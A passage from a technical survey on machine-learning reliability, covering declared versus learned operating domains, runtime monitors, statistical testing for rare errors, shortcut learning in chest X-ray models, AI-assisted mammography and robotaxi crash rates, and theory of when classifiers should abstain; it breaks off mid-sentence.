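### Inside the domain but outside what the model learned

Hodge and colleagues show the declared and learned boundaries together as nested regions. The outermost region, *W*, is everything the system could meet in the world. It contains *C*, the ODD. *C* contains *M*, the part of the domain the model has learned, and *M* contains gaps, labelled *B*, where training went wrong.

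Their example is a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside *C*. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside *C* but outside *M*, because the model may not have learned it. A sign falls into *B* if the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model failed to learn that sign. The manufacturer decides where *C* ends, but the edges of *M* and *B* result from the data and the training, and developers can find them only by testing.

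Some real training data may fall outside the range of conditions declared for a system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a program that finds the runway in pictures taken as an aircraft lands. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64 percent, fell inside the declared range of aircraft positions and angles. The researchers removed the rest before training.

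Tests by Dario and colleagues also show how a model can fail within its declared domain. The program made a mistake on 20.2 percent of 2,212 test images. Medium blur, like that from a badly focused camera, raised the error rate on the same images to 42.1 percent, and strong random noise raised it to 81.6 percent. The declared domain required clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, but did not mention focus or noise. The aircraft's recorded position and angles had not changed either, so checking them could not reveal the difference.

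*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the same kind of gap in a model's internal representation. An image may look valid and lead to a confident output even though the representation lacks the features the model normally relies on. The paper proposes discarding the prediction in such cases.

### Five hard cases

A rare disease may appear in only a handful of the scans used to train a model that reads adult chest scans. A new scan of that disease is in-distribution, because the same process produced the training scans, and it falls within the model's intended use. The model should therefore answer under both definitions. But the disease, like the rare traffic sign, may lie outside what the model learned, and the test data cannot show whether it does. If they contain three scans of the disease and the model gets two right, the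 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on the disease runs from about 9 to 99 percent. A model that names diseases should therefore refuse such a scan, if it can recognise it. A model that only answers "clear" or "disease" may do better to answer, provided its makers have shown that it detects abnormal lungs in general.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists a new scanner among the common causes of covariate shift. Yang and colleagues expect most image classifiers to handle covariate shift rather than refuse to answer, but they make an exception for high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, where they want a model to answer only on "samples exactly from the training distribution".

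The exception makes sense, partly because a new scanner may not fit the formula for covariate shift. If the new machine makes every lung look hazier, haze that used to indicate disease may now be normal, so *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed as well. *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes a change in how machines record the body from a change in the patients. Refusal is right here, but only until the reader has done well on enough test images from the new scanner for the hospital to count that scanner as familiar.

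Whether a system trained before 2019 should refuse to diagnose a COVID-19 scan depends on the answers it can give. A system that has to choose among named diseases should refuse, because COVID-19 is a new class. For a system that answers only "clear" or "disease", the classes are the same as before, and only the inputs have changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts a new pandemic disease as this kind of change, called covariate shift. Such a system may do well to answer, although its accuracy on the new disease is untested. Checking whether the patient fits the intended use would not help either system detect the new disease, since an early COVID-19 patient was an adult with a chest X-ray like any other. The images may not help much either. Hodge and colleagues point out that two things can differ greatly in meaning while sharing visible features,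 and COVID-19 can look like other kinds of pneumonia.

Restricting a car to its declared domain prevents most encounters with foreign traffic signs. A maker can keep a European car away from Chinese signs by keeping it off Chinese roads, without the car having to recognise any of them. Keeping it off British roads likewise avoids the British "50", which a detector of unfamiliar images would probably miss. Under draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a new area, even across a border, may fit within the existing ODD if the maker has considered its conditions. If traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has been shown to handle, the maker must amend the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. A foreign sign could still appear inside the domain, for instance outside a restaurant. The program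 that reads signs should then refuse to name it, but the car need not stop.

The last case is a familiar intersection where a police officer is waving cars through a red light. The training data contained plenty of intersections, red lights and people standing in roads, but not this combination. Dario and colleagues count such atypical interactions between objects as a semantic shift. The perception software does not need to refuse, because it can correctly report a red light and a person. The planning software should refuse if it has learned to stop at red lights but not that an officer overrides them. It should then wait before the intersection and ask for remote help, not stop in the middle. If it has learned to follow an officer's signals, it should go. Excluding such scenes from the ODD would help a city car little, because police can start directing traffic anywhere.

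### Is the boundary the wrong target?

Guérin and colleagues think that developers should worry less about whether an input is unfamiliar and more about whether the answer is wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. Writing *f*(*x*) for the model's answer and *y*(*x*) for the right one, as before, the scope is

$$D_f = \{\,x : f(x) = y(x)\,\}$$

In their view, an ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set differs from the in-distribution region. It excludes some familiar inputs, such as the 127 of 50,000 training pictures that one of their networks mislabelled, and includes some unfamiliar ones, such as the moderately brightened photographs that the network still got right.

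To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues asked what would happen if somebody built a perfect OOD detector. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejected all the unfamiliar images and accepted all the familiar ones. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by an adversary to mislead the network. With two networks, this made 54 tests.

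Even this detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of the 18 tests with new classes. These missed errors were all on familiar images. In the tests with altered images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on finding unfamiliar images or on finding errors.

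The 7 percent figure may not hold in a hospital, because it depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 percent of 10,000 familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. With 10,000 unfamiliar images, a perfect OOD detector catches 95 percent of all errors. With 100 unfamiliar images, it catches only 17 percent. As unfamiliar inputs become rarer, a larger share of the errors occurs on familiar inputs, and OOD detectors are not designed to catch those errors.

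This is a good reason not to treat a novelty detector as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify giving up the two-part requirement, whose first half is about errors on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) nevertheless targets only errors, partly because that avoids defining which inputs are out-of-distribution.

Nobody can see this target while the system is running. Testers in a laboratory know which answers are wrong because every image has a label, but in a clinic the right answer is what the doctor is trying to find out. For a reader with only two answers, the ideal monitor would even make the reader unnecessary, because anyone told that "clear" is wrong knows that the answer is "disease". Scope also includes answers that are right only by luck.

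Dario and colleagues, with Guérin among them, accept the practical point and call the model's scope "purely theoretical", because defining it requires knowing the right answer for every input. A declared domain mostly consists of rules about measurable things such as position and angle. Engineers can verify a monitor that checks such rules, and an authority can certify it. An investigator can determine after a crash whether a car was inside its domain. None of this shows that the car drives correctly inside its domain, so its maker still needs error rates from tests.

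Dario and colleagues tried three monitors on the runway images. One checked the declared domain, one compared simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data, and one looked for signs of error inside the network. On ordinary images, all three caught a similar number of mistakes, but the error monitor needlessly rejected only 6.6 percent of the images, against 15.9 percent for the domain monitor and 15.0 percent for the image monitor. Under the strongest noise, the program was wrong on 81.6 percent of the images, but the error monitor caught mistakes on only 4.7 percent of all images. The image monitor rejected every image, including the 18.4 percent that the program would have got right. Using all three together on the ordinary images cut undetected mistakes from 20.2 to 10.5 percent of images but needlessly rejected 31.1 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that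 the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

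## Correct decisions on familiar inputs: how much accuracy, shown how

A declared domain limits where a system may work, but only tests can show how often the system is right there. Some tests give much stronger evidence than others, and a strict enough standard can require more tests than anyone could carry out.

### What a valid test needs

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, wanted statistically valid tests to be the core of AI certification in Europe. They complained that the European Union's draft AI Act demanded a lot of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They compare a learned system to a kitchen knife trained on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, which then squashes bent cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple. Its buyer needs to know how likely it is to fail when preparing a meal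 in a private European household, and that likelihood would probably be different in a commercial kitchen.

A maker who wants to answer that kind of question needs three things, which together give what Nessler and colleagues call functional trustworthiness:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it;
2. minimum performance requirements that follow from an analysis of the risks;
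3. a test of those requirements on independent random cases from the domain.

The definition is hard to write because nobody has a formula for all the chest X-rays a hospital might take. It has to describe a procedure for collecting them one at a time, including the type of machine, how staff position the patient and which patients count. Engineers who had no part in the development should understand the same thing by it. "Adult chest X-rays" would fail this test because it does not specify which hospitals and machines the images come from, or in what proportions.

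In ordinary engineering, the risk analysis usually takes the failure rate of a part as given. For a learned model, the analysis should instead set performance requirements that limit how often each kind of mistake may happen, and the developers then have to produce a model that meets them.

Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through the engineers' memory. This rules out certifying products on a fixed test set. For example, the 22,433 X-rays held back to test CheXnet belong to a public collection, so anyone developing a chest classifier today could tune it to them, perhaps without meaning to. Such collections are still useful for comparing methods. Nessler and colleagues also oppose rules requiring representative training data, because developers may have good reasons to over-represent rare cases, and only a test of the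 finished model shows whether that worked.

The proposal has since had more effect on private certification than on the law. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit scheme based on functional trustworthiness from the certification company TÜV Austria, where Doms works. The three people who wrote the original proposal all contributed. The paper reports that common problems in practice included badly defined domains and test data that had leaked into training. The final AI Act of 2024 still requires "sufficiently representative" test data, a phrase that Nessler and colleagues had called meaningless without random sampling.

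Even a perfect test of this kind covers only the first half of the requirement, correct decisions on familiar inputs. Nessler and colleagues say that valid measures for inputs outside the defined domain are often very difficult to design and sometimes impossible. In medicine, they rely on the physician to judge whether a patient falls within the domain, which assumes that the physician can tell.

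### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a system has an error rate of *p* and that testers try it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it makes no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it does make none, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is the value of *p* that would have made this lucky result only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

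Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and tests a program on all of them.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free tests needed | Time at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300,000 years |

A single error raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would then need 4.7 billion cases for the last row. Even a program whose true error rate is half the permitted rate has only a 22 percent chance of passing the error-free test. For a 90 percent chance, its true error rate would have to be about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

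All of this assumes independent cases. A car camera recording 30 frames a second would produce three billion frames in just over three years of continuous filming, but consecutive frames show almost the same street. If the software misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. The number of independent tests is therefore closer to the number of different scenes than to the number of frames.

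### From 97 percent to one error in a billion

The National Academies committee compared a target of one error in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, with the 97.0 percent accuracy of EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019. That figure uses a lenient measure, which counts a picture as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. With one guess, the same network scored 84.3 percent. Newer networks have passed 90 percent on one guess, which is still far from the target. The target also needs a unit, since one error in a billion pictures is a different requirement from one in a billion hours of operation. In aviation, engineers commonly apply the figure to catastrophic failures per hour of flight.

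Training does not get a single classifier to 10⁻⁹, whatever the unit, and the table shows that ordinary testing could hardly confirm such a low rate. The committee proposes making the system safer than its learned parts, which could mean adding radar and lidar that work when the camera fails.

Redundant sensors are appealing because they could reduce both missed detections and the amount of testing needed. Suppose each sensor, with its software, misses 3 percent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, two sensors will both miss the same pedestrian 0.09 percent of the time, and six will all miss the same pedestrian about 0.7 times in a billion. Testers could then check each sensor separately with a few thousand cases instead of needing three billion.

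But suppose one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects every sensor at once. Then all the sensors miss the same 0.03 percent of pedestrians, 300,000 times the target, however many sensors the engineers add. Thick fog, for example, degrades both cameras and lidar, and a fault in a shared power supply can disable everything. Several networks trained on recordings from the same fleet may all fail on a vehicle the fleet never encountered, so unfamiliar inputs are among the most likely reasons for learned components to fail together. A company that claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for its combined system has to show that shared failures are rarer than that, which would again take three billion tests if it relied on random testing alone.

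Redundancy can also increase false alarms, because a car that brakes when any one of six sensors reports a pedestrian will brake for the false alarms of all six. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in 1 percent of empty scenes, the car will brake unnecessarily in nearly 6 percent of them. Engineers can require two sensors to agree, but then the car won't brake for a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects. In Frueh's article, Dietterich asks for designs that detect when a mistake is probably happening and switch to a more reliable backup, an approach that depends heavily on how well the system detects mistakes.

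### What a good average can hide

A test score is an average, so a small group of patients barely affects it. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test images show patients with an unusual chest shape, and that a program is right on only half of these but on 96 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 95.1 percent. Random testing is also slow to reveal the problem, because 300 random images would include only about six of these patients. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent for this group requires 300 error-free images from it, or around 15,000 random ones. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical cases more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but the testers must first suspect that the group matters.

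A program can also reach a good average by taking a shortcut, which means relying on something unrelated to the disease, as the Covid detector did with the space above patients' shoulders. The best-known study of this with chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept 3,807 from Indiana University for an outside test. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from each of the other two sources.

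Each network's score is the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two institutions but 0.815 on the images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the images from those two institutions. Networks could follow such a rule, since one trained to identify the institution was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, apparently with help from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

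This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the shortcut, so Zech and colleagues varied how much the shortcut would help. When they chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those institutions. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one of them, the network's score on images from the two institutions rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

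The result is a problem for any testing scheme, including that of Nessler and colleagues. A random sample from NIH and Mount Sinai together would have given a valid estimate of how well the network ranks images from that mixture. But the shortcut would have raised the network's score, because the institution predicts pneumonia in the combined data. Scoring each hospital separately would help, since the hospital's mark cannot distinguish one Mount Sinai patient from another. The National Academies committee wants specific tests for such spurious correlations, and better tools for explaining a model's answers.

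In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yuzhe Yang, Yujia Liu and colleagues (2025) found related problems in newer, larger models that had learned from X-rays together with text. On five X-ray collections from around the world, the models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than board-certified radiologists did, and the rates were higher still for groups such as Black women. The models' internal representations also contained a lot of demographic information, which makes a demographic shortcut possible, though a model may encode a patient's sex or race without using it to diagnose.

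### Breast screening: a randomised trial

The strongest current evidence from medicine is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them spot suspicious areas. After 19 women were excluded, the analysis covered 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

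The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did.

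The evidence for an improvement is the higher sensitivity, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI across ages and breast densities, which makes weak subgroups like those described above somewhat less likely. It was also higher for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

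This trial comes close to what Nessler and colleagues ask for. The women were new cases from the population the program was meant to serve, and the protocol set the minimum performance in advance, as a margin relative to existing practice rather than an absolute threshold such as 10⁻⁹. Screening with AI still missed about one cancer in five, but the result is impressive because two radiologists working without AI missed more.

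The trial tested a program together with radiologists, at least one of whom looked at every image, so it provides little evidence of how the program would do alone. It used a single AI product and one type of mammography machine, and the women were all in the Swedish screening programme, so hospitals in other countries would need evidence that their machines and patients are similar enough. Some of the 53,043 women must have had unusual images, and the radiologists were there to deal with them. The published rates do not show how the program scored those images, and it could have sent a misleading one to a single radiologist instead of two.

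### Robotaxis: fewer crashes than which drivers?

No one has run a randomised trial of robotaxis, so researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most recent independent comparison, supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. The researchers used the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, which until June 2025 covered even the slightest contact. Human drivers do not report a scraped bumper to the police, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent of the 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

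Only Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes.

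Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. The overall reduction in injury crashes is very similar in the two analyses, but their human benchmarks are very different.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cities, Teoh and colleagues** | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| **All cities, Waymo** | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
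| **San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues** | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| **San Francisco, Waymo** | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times that of Teoh and colleagues. This is partly because Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police and multiplies the human rate by about 1.5 to account for them. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, and dense streets have more crashes. Waymo's method seems better suited to comparing its cars with the driving they replace, but it depends on more modelling, and the company has an interest in the answer. The rates in the first column are also lower because Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes that they thought nobody would have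 reported. Waymo's count is therefore not comparable with their benchmark, and combining the two would give a reduction of only 47 percent in San Francisco.

Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because nobody was in the Waymo vehicle in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated this effect by comparing the outcomes of crashes, which requires no mileage data. Someone was injured in 28.1 percent of the driverless crashes and 65.6 percent of the human ones. When only driverless cars with someone inside were counted, their figure rose to 43.8 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars cannot fully explain Waymo's lower figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

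People also disagree about which human drivers should set the standard. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that doing better than this average does not make a car "safe". According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman would compare the car with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the context. After a crash during a chaotic school drop-off in Santa Monica, he would ask whether the car should have been going more slowly, however fast it reacted. Waymo does use a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in its research, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their real crash rate.

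Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. Miller (2026) quotes a report by the group Impact NYC that found Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller rejects the finding, and Waymo's figures make it hard to believe. They imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the for-hire fleet would need fewer than one per 90 million miles to have a lower rate. Waymo also lists no driverless miles in New York, so the comparison has to be between Waymo's crashes in other cities and the for-hire fleet's crashes in New York.

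Fatal crashes are too rare for any of these data to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and Waymo's cars had none in 50 million. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a fatal crash every 17 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo considers even its current mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

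The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers on the streets where they operate is strong on the whole, and it holds even when the benchmark changes a lot. But the reduction varies by city. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, the overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin, based on two crashes, was 3 percent above the human one. Both analyses leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also pools its results across many software versions, although it evaluates each new version before release. Nessler and colleagues hold that only a new test can show whether an update to such a system made it better or worse.

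A crash rate is also a very poor measure of how a car handles rare, unfamiliar situations, even when the record includes them. Suppose a car meets an unknown kind of vehicle once in a million miles and crashes in a tenth of those encounters. These crashes would account for 0.1 of Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles, too little to notice in a total based on 64 crashes. As with Reader A and the new disease, the weakness would show in the total only once such cases became more common.

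## When to refuse, and what refusal can guarantee

Rare inputs barely affect a test score or a crash rate, so a system that may encounter them needs a rule for when to withhold its answer. The best-known rule weighs the harm of a mistake against the harm of handing the case over. It relies on probability estimates that can be badly wrong for unfamiliar inputs, and since the 1980s theorists have looked for guarantees that don't depend on those estimates. Some exist, but they require assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a hospital than in a moving car.

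### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is to refuse whenever the best available answer has a higher expected loss than refusing. It is named after C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s.

For the X-ray reader, let *p* be the chance, given the image, that the patient is ill. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease 50 and a referral to a radiologist 0.3, while a right answer costs nothing. The expected costs are then

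$$\text{clear: } 50p \qquad\quad \text{disease: } 1-p \qquad\quad \text{referral: } 0.3$$

"Clear" has a lower expected loss than a referral when 50*p* < 0.3, which means the chance of disease is below 0.6 percent. "Disease" has a lower expected loss than a referral when 1 − *p* < 0.3, which means the chance is above 70 percent. The reader should refer everyone in between.

| Chance of disease | Cost of "clear" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of referral | Best choice |
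|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2%** | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | "Clear" |
| **5%** | 2.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Refer |
| **90%** | 45.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | "Disease" |

For the second patient, "clear" would be right 95 percent of the time, so a program that answers whenever its top score exceeds 0.9 would clear this patient, although a referral has a much lower average loss. A single confidence threshold suits only problems in which every mistake is equally bad. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*, Chow's rule is to refuse when the top probability is below 1 − *c*. A threshold of 0.9 therefore treats a refusal as a tenth as bad as a mistake.

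The loss from refusing can also be too high to make it worthwhile. Without referrals, the reader should switch from "clear" to "disease" at a 2 percent chance of disease, where both answers have an expected loss of 0.98. If the loss from a referral is higher than that, the reader should never make one.

The figure of 0.3 also assumes that the radiologist makes no mistakes. If the radiologist misses one ill patient in ten, the expected cost of a referral rises to 0.3 + 5*p*. The limit for "clear" hardly moves, from 0.6 to 0.67 percent, but the limit for "disease" falls from 70 percent to just under 12 percent. This removes most of the range in which refusal made sense. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, allow for such mistakes by giving refusals a separate cost for each true class. In this example, the cost of a referral is 5.3 for an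 ill patient and 0.3 for a healthy one.

### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are right, and a program's scores are at best estimates of them. Engineers therefore also measure how refusal works in practice. Let *f*(*x*) be the program's answer, *y* the right one, and *g*(*x*) = 1 if the program answers and 0 if it refuses. Two numbers describe the result:

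$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[g(x)=1] \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\Pr[f(x)\neq y \text{ and } g(x)=1]}{\Pr[g(x)=1]}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the program answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A program that would make 60 mistakes if it answered all of 1,000 images might, with a threshold, answer 800 and get 8 wrong. Its coverage would then be 80 percent and its selective risk 1 percent. Of the 200 refusals, 52 would prevent mistakes and 148 would be false refusals.

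A perfect threshold rule would have refused only the 60 mistakes and answered the other 940 images correctly. A program comes closer to this the more consistently its scores rank its mistakes below its correct answers. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that the usual ways of recalibrating scores do not improve this ranking. They change the scores but keep the cases in the same order, so at a given coverage the program still refuses the same ones.

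To choose a threshold, Dietterich takes *N* held-out cases with known answers, sorts them by score, and picks the lowest threshold above which a share 1 − *ε* of the answers are right. Since this amounts to trying many thresholds, the winner may owe some of its success to luck. The error bound therefore has to cover all thresholds at once. If

$$N > \frac{1}{\eta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate is at most *ε* + *η*. For a margin *η* of one percentage point and 95 percent certainty, this takes about 37,000 held-out cases. A margin of two points takes about 9,200. The inequality behind the bound concerns shares of all the held-out cases, so if the program answers only half of them, the margin on its selective risk is about twice as wide.

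Dietterich tried thresholding on handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0.87, the program was right on 99.87 percent of the digits it answered, but it refused a third of all the digits.

Like a test score, the bound no longer holds when new cases come from a different process. If 99 percent of the answers above the threshold are right at one hospital, the share could be 80 percent or 30 percent at a second hospital with a different scanner, and nobody can tell which from the first hospital's images.

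An adversary can do more damage because, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*, anyone who finds a single confident mistake can submit it repeatedly. If every new input is a copy of that mistake, selective risk is 100 percent, however well the program did on the held-out cases.

### Too close to call, or too strange

A program can refuse an input because it is ambiguous or because it is unlike the training data. In an ambiguity refusal, the program may send an ordinary chest X-ray to a radiologist because a faint shadow makes the diagnosis uncertain. In a novelty refusal, it may reject an X-ray of a knee because the training data contained nothing similar.

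Chow's rule, applied to a classifier's own scores, handles only ambiguity. Suppose the true chances for an image are 9 percent pneumonia, 1 percent tuberculosis and 90 percent a new disease. A classifier trained only on pneumonia and tuberculosis has to divide all the probability between them, so it will report 90 percent pneumonia even if it has learned their relative chances perfectly. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that a confidence threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions in such cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared sixteen refusal methods and found that they refused inputs near the boundary between two classes but had difficulty with changed data, because all were designed for ambiguity.

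A rule that combines the two kinds of refusal has to let through only the familiar inputs that the classifier gets right, which is how *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) defines the task. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule by extending Chow's comparison of costs. Let *π* be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let *p*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*) be how likely the familiar and unfamiliar processes are to produce the input *x*. If *x* is familiar, the best answer has an expected cost of *r*(*x*) and a refusal costs *c*. If it is unfamiliar, answering costs *u* and refusing costs *v*. Answering is then more expensive than refusing when

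$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,u \;>\; (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,c + \pi\,p_O(x)\,v$$

Dividing by (1 − *π*)*p*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) and rearranging gives the rule. Refuse when

$$r(x) + (u-v)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} \;>\; c$$

The first term measures ambiguity and the second novelty. If no inputs are unfamiliar, *π* is zero and only Chow's rule is left.

Suppose one image in 100 is unfamiliar, answering an unfamiliar image incurs a loss of 10, and each referral incurs a loss of 0.3. The reader gives an image a 0.1 percent chance of disease, so answering "clear" has an expected loss of only 0.05, and Chow's rule would accept that answer. The combined rule refuses the image if the unfamiliar process is more than about 2.6 times as likely to produce it as the familiar one.

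Franc and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data. Each method had to accept at least 70 percent of the familiar inputs and at most 20 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A rule with separate scores for ambiguity and novelty had a selective risk of 13.3 percent. Two rules with a single score had selective risks of 14.3 percent and 15.7 percent, and a third could not meet the conditions.

Nobody knows *p*<sub>O</sub>, which would have to describe diseases that have not appeared yet and vehicles that nobody has built. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that developers either substitute an existing novelty score that needs only familiar data, or estimate the ratio from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar real inputs. Either way, how well the rule works depends on how accurate the estimate is, which has to be tested experimentally.

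### Unanimity

Another approach is to seek guarantees that hold wherever the inputs come from. Goldwasser and colleagues trace this approach to Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan, who in 1988 asked for a form of reliable learning with no errors and few refusals. But two years later, Kivinen showed that under this definition, learning just a rectangle can take exponentially many examples, even when the training and test inputs come from the same simple process.

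Under the unanimity principle of Khani, Rinard and Liang, a system answers only when all the models that fit the training data agree. If the true rule is among those models, a unanimous answer must match it and so cannot be wrong. This holds for any input, including one that an adversary has chosen, but the principle does not limit how often the system refuses.

For example, suppose a blood test gives a reading between 0 and 100, and patients are ill exactly when their reading lies in some unknown interval. In the training data, patients with readings of 40, 48 and 60 were ill, and patients with readings of 20 and 80 were healthy. Every interval that fits these data includes all readings from 40 to 60 and excludes those of 20 or below and 80 or above. The program can answer in those ranges, but it has to refuse between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 80, where some of the fitting intervals include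 a reading and others exclude it.

Now suppose that all the training patients were healthy. A very short interval could lie around any reading that is not in the training data. For every new reading, then, one interval that fits the training data gives "ill" and another gives "healthy", so the program will refuse them all. A large neural network has a similar problem, because it can fit the training data in a huge number of ways, and some of these will disagree about almost any new X-ray.

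Checking every model that fits the training data would also be slow. For models that are matrices (tables of numbers), Liang and colleagues use a shortcut. They pick two fitting models "randomly enough", and the system refuses to answer when the two disagree. Two models picked this way will almost never agree by chance on a question when the training data don't determine the answer. They tested the method on a program that interprets questions about US geography, such as the population of Texas, using 800 questions for training and 280 for testing.

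### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to refuse less by tolerating a few errors and examining the new inputs before deciding what to refuse. They call the old process *P* and the new one *Q*, which gives PQ learning its name. The learner receives labelled examples from *P* and unlabelled ones from *Q*. With high probability, it must then achieve both

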